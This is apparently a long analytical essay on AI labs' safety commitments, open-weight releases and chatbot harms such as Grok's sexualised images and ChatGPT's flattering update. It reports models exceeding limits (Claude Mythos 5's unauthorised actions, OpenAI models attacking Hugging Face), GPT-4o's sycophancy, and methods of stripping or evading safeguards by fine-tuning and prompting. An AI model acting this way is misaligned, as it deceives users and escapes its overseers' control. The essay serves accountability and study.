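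No clause of the RSP required Anthropic to hold back its best model. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its two delay clauses concern automated research. Anthropic held the model back only weeks after giving up the general promise, which is good evidence that its caution did not depend on the policy's text. However, it may have given up less revenue than it seems, because very large models are expensive to run and the programme brought Anthropic publicity and closer ties with major customers. Anthropic has released later Mythos models, so the restriction did not last for the whole series.

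#### The pauses of summer and autumn

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) reported the company as saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Within about three months Anthropic had paused alone. Fortune (2026) reported that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. One was a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's pause that summer lasted two weeks.

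Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November. The accounts differ on what Anthropic postponed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, writes that Anthropic had delayed training, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, specifies pretraining, the first and largest stage, which moved from November to January. Training is the likelier reading, because the passage that Johnson quotes treats the release pause as a different measure. In all, Anthropic took four steps:

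- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- It would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and says he hopes to formalise them. He still calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

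#### How much the delays prove

These delays are evidence that Anthropic stayed cautious after its promise ended. They also weaken Kaplan's argument, since Anthropic evidently saw some value in slowing down even if its competitors didn't. The argument may hold for a pause of a year, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise a pause of weeks.

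Anthropic also faced outside pressure in November. It listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a statement accusing Anthropic of taking severe risks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who work for the center, report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm in the short run. Its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious setback.

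### How the other labs loosened their promises

Anthropic wrote a broad exception for competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own within about six months.

| Lab and date | What less careful competitors allow it to do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards | A competitor has passed, or is about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic must press the US government to act |
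| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decline to adopt safeguards in its own framework | Depends on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reduce its safeguards | A competitor has released a similarly dangerous model; OpenAI must say so and remain more protective |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without a delay | A close race with at least one careless competitor |

Google's change was the most similar to Anthropic's later one. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if its safeguards were not ready. In its February 2025 framework, it instead presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them would depend partly on other companies. Anthropic made the same move a year later and explained it at much greater length.

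In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level. But a model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If another company had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own added nothing. The Future of Life Institute judges that Meta has since weakened even this promise.

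Williams and Freund worried that others would use version 3.0 as an excuse to promise less. Google and OpenAI had already weakened their promises before it came out. xAI moved the other way in June 2026, when it added a promise to halt development.

On paper, Anthropic no longer has the strictest pause clause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a halt at the Critical level whether or not a competitor is close behind, although the framework's exception for competitors could weaken the safeguards that follow. Anthropic differs more in what it lets outsiders see. It regularly publishes judgements of its overall risk, including risk from models it has not released, and METR has publicly disagreed with one of them. Its trustees can also demand an outside review.

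Anthropic postponed training in November without a new accident, whereas OpenAI slowed down in August after its models had attacked another company. Amodei has said that Anthropic's delay could go on if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic would give up more by extending the delay while competitors train their next models than it has by any choice since February, and the RSP leaves that decision to its management.

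## Releasing model weights for anyone to download: Meta and the others

Anthropic could restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it kept control of the model's weights. Meta gave up that control over its leading models from 2023 to 2025 by letting outsiders download the Llama family. It withheld the weights of its first Muse model in April 2026, then published those of a later one in October. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also released weights, though generally not those of their best current models, while Anthropic has released none.

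### What a release changes

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A lab can't undo the release, because it can remove its own download link but not the copies on other people's machines. If a lab keeps a model on its own servers and finds that the model helps people make a pathogen, it can retrain the model, tighten the filters or switch it off.

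Users can also remove the safeguards. A model learns late in its training to refuse harmful requests, and a little more training, called fine-tuning, can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Users can simply leave out any filters that run outside the model.

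The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can watch for misuse, but a determined person can avoid those companies. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training it further. Businesses need such tools to adapt the model to their work, but people can also use them to remove its refusals.

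The danger of an open-weight model depends on what it can do without safeguards, and on how much that adds to what people can already download. A small or old model usually adds little, but the strongest open-weight model in the world might add a lot.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can rarely check a closed lab's safety tests. With an open-weight model, any researcher can repeat the tests, look inside the model and publish the results without asking permission. Meta (2025) made this argument in its first safety framework, and it is a good one. But much of the scrutiny starts only after the model is released, too late for a bad result to prevent the release.

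Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) adds that openness gives people expensive technology for free and so encourages competition. Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines, and no supplier can cut off their access to the model. The Next Web (2026) credited Llama as the foundation for thousands of applications and research projects.

Mark Zuckerberg's main safety argument for open models is that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop people who misuse them, provided everyone has models of a similar generation. He wrote this in 2024, as Time reported. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied that some large actors are themselves dangerous, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

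Zuckerberg developed the argument in Meta's essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, everyone could make their systems more secure. On this view, the worst outcome is a few labs training powerful models and keeping them to themselves.

The argument works best for cybersecurity, because finding a flaw helps the defender as well as the attacker. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which relied on openly available models to respond to its break-in. OpenAI's own unreleased and hosted models carried out that attack, so keeping weights closed had not prevented it. But defenders benefit only if they repair a flaw before someone exploits it, and a hospital with a small technical staff may need months. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start,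 which an open release can't do because attackers get the model on the same day.

Defence is much slower in biology, since one group could spread a pathogen long before anyone had a vaccine. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents for judging this risk, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but with open weights Meta could change only its next release, and the dangerous model would stay in circulation. His proposal to control the physical materials for weapons would help more, because it works whichever model an attacker uses.

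The technology newsletter Platformer objected that the essay redefines AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. Zuckerberg does discuss control, but he expects many competing AI agents to keep one another in check. That works only if most of the agents reliably do what their users want, a problem safety researchers have yet to solve.

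### From Llama to Muse

Meta was more cautious with its first release than with later ones. In February 2023 it offered the LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone posted them online about a week later. Meta then published the weights of the next three generations itself.

| Model | Date | Weights | Risk testing that Meta published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, then leaked | Bias, toxic language and false statements |
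| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Released, except for one size | Attacks by human testers, including on weapons topics |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Released | Uplift trials for hacking and for chemical and biological attacks |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Released | A short summary in the model card |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Safety results, including refusals on biological weapons |
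| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Released | None mentioned in Fortune's launch report |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Opened in October 2026 | Closed at first, then released | A model card, with a full report to follow |

Meta published its most informative tests with Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best closed models of its time. In one trial, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking exercises, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some with only the internet. Meta found no significant advantage from the model in either trial. Meta at least tried to measure what the model added, although a written plan is a poor measure of laboratory skill.

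Llama 4 was Meta's first major release after it adopted a safety framework, but Meta published less evidence with it than with Llama 3. In the model card, Meta says it assessed the risks from weapons and hacking and concludes that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but it gives no scores from those assessments. Meta had published a long research paper on Llama 3 but did not release a comparable one with Llama 4.

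In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025) because superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" (quoted by The Decoder). This was a smaller reversal than it seemed, because in 2024, the year he called open source necessary for a good AI future, he had also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make open-sourcing unsafe (Fortune, 2025).

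Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one test about biological weapons. This is useful evidence of safety for a hosted model, since Meta can also filter and monitor what users do. It would be much weaker evidence for an open-weight model, because a user could train the refusals away.

In August Meta changed course again. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, training the small models to learn from the larger Muse Spark.

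Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires. It put detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The card may be enough for SB 53, but the full report on an open-weight model should come before the release, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. Google and xAI were weeks late in publishing their reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but they could still have withdrawn those models if readers had found a serious problem.

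### How Meta's framework handles open release

Under both the February 2025 framework and the April 2026 revision, Meta rates how dangerous a model would be in the form it plans to release. Neither document has a rule for when Meta should publish weights. If a model passes, Meta can still keep it closed for commercial reasons.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models rated High | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
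| Dangers covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Attackers considered for an open release | People who add tools to the model | Also people who retrain it |
| Policy on openness | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | No such statement; Meta may share weights if its process allows |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

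The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission in 2025 that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised Meta's framework for covering only misuse by people. In 2026 Meta extended the framework to cover risks other than misuse by people, and also loosened its promise to stop developing the most dangerous models.

The change for models rated High is smaller than it looks, because under the 2025 text Meta already had to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, the level at which Meta could release it. The revision makes that route to release explicit. Meta dated the revision 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, but the timing alone does not show that the model would have failed the older rules.

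Meta's revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is more useful on how to test a model before publishing its weights. To test hacking ability, Meta starts with simple exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the chance of at least one success in ten reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model High and does not release it in that form until it has run harder tests. The test is sensitive, since a model that succeeds in only 13% of its attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

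Meta's test results for a model can differ between open and closed release. Before offering a hosted model to developers, Meta tests it with the tools they might add. Before publishing weights, it also fine-tunes the model to bring out more of its hacking ability. Suppose a model scores 70% with added tools and 80% after fine-tuning, and only the higher score triggers harder tests. Meta could offer the hosted model straight away but would have to run those tests before releasing the weights.

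The framework is less convincing on safeguards. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a biology test, and at least 40% of the time under common attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests made with those attacks, although Meta says it may set stricter limits where the risk is greater. On a hosted service, other filters might stop some of those answers.

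Such figures mean little for an open-weight model unless Meta measures them after someone has tried to train the refusals away. Under the framework, Meta should consider attackers who can do this. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open reports "strong safeguards" but does not say whether they survived retraining, or how dangerous the model was without them.

The approval process also has a conflict of interest. Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, leads the group that builds the models and can approve their release. In August, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would also approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That could help, particularly if the board publishes the criteria, but Zuckerberg has the votes to replace the directors.

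### What the other labs have released

OpenAI published the most relevant test of an open-weight model's danger. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since 2019, it trained the larger of the two versions to be harmful. OpenAI gave the model web access and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. It also trained the model as an agent on hacking exercises. This training approximates what a capable attacker could do with the weights.

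Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not add substantially to what attackers could already download. The test can't rule out that someone will later find a better training method. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Meta added a similar test to its framework eight months after the gpt-oss release.

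Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024, but it keeps its larger main models, Gemini, closed. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said that the model's improved scientific ability had led it to test whether the model could help people make harmful substances, and that the risk was low. Keeping the open models small limits the danger, but it also means that outside researchers can't examine the weights of Google's most capable models.

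xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, weeks after Musk had sued OpenAI, partly for keeping its technology closed. This was a raw model that xAI had not trained to refuse anything. In August 2025 xAI also released Grok 2.5, by then about a year old. It published no results of tests for dangerous abilities with either model. Both were well behind the best models of the day, so the added danger was probably small, but xAI gave outsiders no evidence for that.

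Anthropic keeps all its Claude weights closed. Dario Amodei gave the main reason to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when he said that a company that controls a model can monitor its use, change it and cut off a user who abuses it, but loses these options when it releases the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also requires it to protect the weights of its strongest models from theft, which would be pointless if it published them. But Anthropic makes its money by selling access to Claude, so this caution also protects its income.

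### Belief, business or carelessness

Meta's safety lapses were that it told outsiders little about how it tested Llama 4 and released Muse Spark Open before publishing the full evaluation report. Releasing weights was not in itself a lapse, since none of the joint promises forbade it and Meta's trials on Llama 3.1 gave it some reason to think the added danger was small.

Zuckerberg's belief in openness seems sincere, and people with no stake in Meta share parts of it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees that open-source AI is important for defending computer systems, but adds that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

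Meta has been open about its commercial interest in releasing model weights. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving models away cost it little and weakened companies that sold them. Its position had changed by April 2026, when, according to *Life After Llama*, Meta was previewing developer access to Muse Spark in the style of a paid product and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

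Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Meta's mix of open and closed models as a hedge, with Meta keeping its biggest models closed where it thought they gave it an advantage.

Meta has also given safety as a reason. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reports that the company planned to start with closed versions to manage safety risks and to protect details of the models. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April but opened a more advanced version in October, so safety alone does not explain its decisions. The extra safety training may account for some of the change. So may the progress of Chinese open-weight models, which meant that Meta's release added less to what was already available. Meta also had business reasons to reopen. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness gave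 it a political argument for government support.

The release terms also fit a business strategy. Meta's licence lets many developers use Muse Spark Open for free but restricts commercial use. Meta released the weights of version 1.2 six weeks after it launched a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would release the newer model's weights. Legal advantages probably matter less, since the European Union's exemption for open-source AI does not cover the most capable models.

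Meta's openness is therefore only partly stable. It has released strong models in several years and has gone further than the other four labs. But after Llama 4 it went 18 months without releasing the weights of a leading model. Its controlling shareholder stayed the same over that time, but its policy changed with its commercial position. There is also little evidence in Meta's record that a worrying test result would stop a release. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because it had not had enough time to test it.

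## Harmful outputs and how companies respond: Grok and its competitors

A lab cannot withdraw model weights it has published, but it can change or switch off a chatbot on its own servers within hours. So how quickly a company fixes a harmful chatbot, and whether the fault returns, is a fair measure of its care. xAI's Grok had three widely reported failures between May 2025 and January 2026. xAI stopped the first two within about a day. In the third, Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, and xAI restricted one part of the product but left others open. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also had serious failures or lawsuits, some over deaths.

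### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. Anyone on X can tag the account under a post, and Grok replies in public. Its replies depend partly on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that xAI writes.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill the country's white people. The replies went on for several hours. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock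 monitoring team.

In February, users had also found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee for making the change without asking. By xAI's own account, twice in three months one person had been able to rewrite the instructions of a public product. Musk has promoted claims about South Africa similar to Grok's, which made some critics suspicious, but xAI's statement is the only direct account of how the South Africa change came about.

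### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of the established media, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. In its new published instructions, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

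xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a more detailed cause. A software update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok copied them. xAI said it had removed the old code and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

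The fixes xAI promised in May did not prevent this. A review that stops a lone employee from editing the prompt does little against a faulty update that the company itself releases. Publishing the prompts did help, because outsiders could read the new instruction. xAI wanted Grok to be less restrained, but there is no evidence that the company wanted it to praise Hitler.

The problem came back in milder forms. Days after xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again. In November, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted a correction, and French prosecutors added the original post to an existing investigation of X.

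### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

xAI had offered sexual content on purpose for months. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, according to TechSpot, and consumer groups asked American regulators that month to investigate it. In December xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to Virginia's later lawsuit, as described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could now reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in public.

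Use of the tool jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a 14-fold increase.

#### How many images

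The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

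The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The larger figure depends more on the center's definition, which included people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Nor can anyone tell from a picture whether the person in it consented or is even real. The study therefore doesn't establish how many of the images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

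Other counts suggest that the center had the scale about right:

| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million when applied to all 4.4 million |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |

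AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also found that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, though that figure includes images that were not sexualised. Musk sued the center in 2023 over its hate speech research, and a judge dismissed the case. Readers who distrust the center because of that dispute can use the newspaper's figure, which is lower but still very large.

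#### What xAI restricted, and when

- On 2 January the Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. Grok writes that account's posts automatically, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff had concluded. X's own spokesperson said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.
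- On 8 January X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users. Those users could still undress people, and Grok's website still did it for free, according to Futurism, which dates the change to 9 January.
- On 14 January X said it would stop everyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to stop "undressing" edits where they are illegal.
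- On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the account now mostly refused to put women in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

The first restriction, which limited the tool to paying subscribers, came eight days after the surge began. It sharply reduced the number of images, but it was a poor safeguard because the person in the photograph is harmed just as much when the user is a subscriber.

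Musk argued in his defence that other chatbots and editing tools could alter images in the same way (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*). He was partly right, since Wired had reported in December that people were getting round the safeguards on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. But Reuters compared the chatbots more closely in January, after X had announced the new limits. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, about three quarters overall. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests.

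### The inquiries and lawsuits over the images

| Authority | Action | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opened an inquiry into X on 12 January 2026 | Deciding in October whether X broke the law |
| European Commission | Opened an inquiry into X on 26 January | Still open in early December |
| California's attorney general | Opened an inquiry into xAI on 14 January | No outcome announced by late November |
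| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Awaiting a ruling |
| New Mexico | Sued on 1 December | Awaiting a ruling |

Ofcom (2026) is examining whether X met its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The inquiry entered its decision phase in mid-October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the inquiry to illegal content and complaint handling. The same article cites Reuters as reporting that Grok was still sexualising people without their consent, but it's unclear whether Ofcom or Reuters found this. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision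 and consider X's reply before making a final one.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had already fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US government (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should first have enforced its existing law.

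California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after he opened his inquiry, demanding immediate action to stop Grok from making and spreading such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported that there had been no further news by 23 November. Bonta sued OpenAI, by contrast, about four months after the Hugging Face breach.

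#### What the states allege

Virginia and Oregon brought separate but similar cases under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. He also says X misled people in January about how much it had restricted Grok. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

One of Virginia's allegations is easier to check than the rest because it concerns instructions xAI published. Jones says xAI told Grok in these instructions to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Such a rule might stop a chatbot from refusing harmless requests about young adults, but it creates an obvious danger to children in a tool that makes sexual pictures.

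New Mexico has gone further by suing Musk personally as well as his companies. It alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of people in the state, including real children. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state also alleges repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, but that the state's announcement doesn't date them. A warning before December 2025 would show that xAI knew the risk when it released the editing tool. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation and the surrender of profits. If a court counted 50 images as 50 violations, the penalty would be only $250,000, so surrendering the profits could cost the defendants more.

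The company, which now calls its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the first two suits by calling such images "abhorrent". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the company's claim that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. The record supports this only in part. xAI tightened protections within two weeks, but when it restricted the account on X, it left the app and website open.

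Three Tennessee teenagers also brought a class action in March 2026. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a later proposed class action alleging that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train it further.

### OpenAI's flattering update and the Raine lawsuit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported people's doubts about taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

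OpenAI said on 2 May that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, and the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The company called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future launches.

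The lawsuit against OpenAI by Adam Raine's parents is more serious. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed. His parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in 2024 to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

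Even so, OpenAI admitted on the day the parents sued that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation went on. It introduced parental controls in late September, a month after the suit and more than five months after Adam's death. Seven more suits over ChatGPT followed in November 2025, four of them about suicides.

### Meta's written rules on children

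Meta's case is unusual because its written rules allowed the harmful behaviour. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could say. It permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called such passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

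The Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and that employees had raised concerns. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but added some restrictions. The written permission stayed in place until August. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. New Mexico later filed internal Meta messages in a separate case against the company. They showed that safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots for minors.

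Meta's rule was more clearly deliberate than most of Grok's harmful outputs, although it concerned conversation, not images of real children. Meta also confirmed that the document was authentic, while the claims about warnings inside xAI rest on allegations and unnamed sources.

### The wrongful-death claims involving Google

The first claims against Google concerned a chatbot made by another company, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued both companies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Two former Google engineers had founded Character.AI. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Google said it had never designed or managed the chatbot. A judge let the case against both companies proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 they agreed to settle it and several similar suits, which does not establish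 that either company was at fault.

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, alleging that it drew his son into a delusion and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. This is the more relevant case for judging Google DeepMind, but so far it is an allegation about one person.

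### How the cases compare

| Case | Designed or accidental | Warnings from staff | Speed of repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Deliberate edit, unauthorised according to xAI | None known | Within a day | Similar edit three months earlier |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Looser tone designed, extremism apparently accidental | None known | About 16 hours | Holocaust denial in November 2025 |
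| Grok's sexualised images | Sexual content designed; no evidence that xAI intended images of children | Alleged and reported | First limit after eight days, incomplete after three weeks | Continued despite the limits |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Accidental | Yes, OpenAI admits it | About four days | OpenAI did not restore that version |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | Disputed | Alleged | Parental controls after five months | Further suits |
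| Meta's rules on minors | Written permission | Yes, in internal messages | Four months after the first press report | Partial repair in April failed to remove the rule |
| Gemini and Jonathan Gavalas | Disputed | None known | Unclear | Unclear |

xAI does not stand out for overriding internal warnings. The clearest case of a company overriding its testers is OpenAI's, which OpenAI itself made public. In February 2026, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that safety staff at X had repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities. The report agrees with New Mexico's allegation but is weaker evidence than an admission like OpenAI's.

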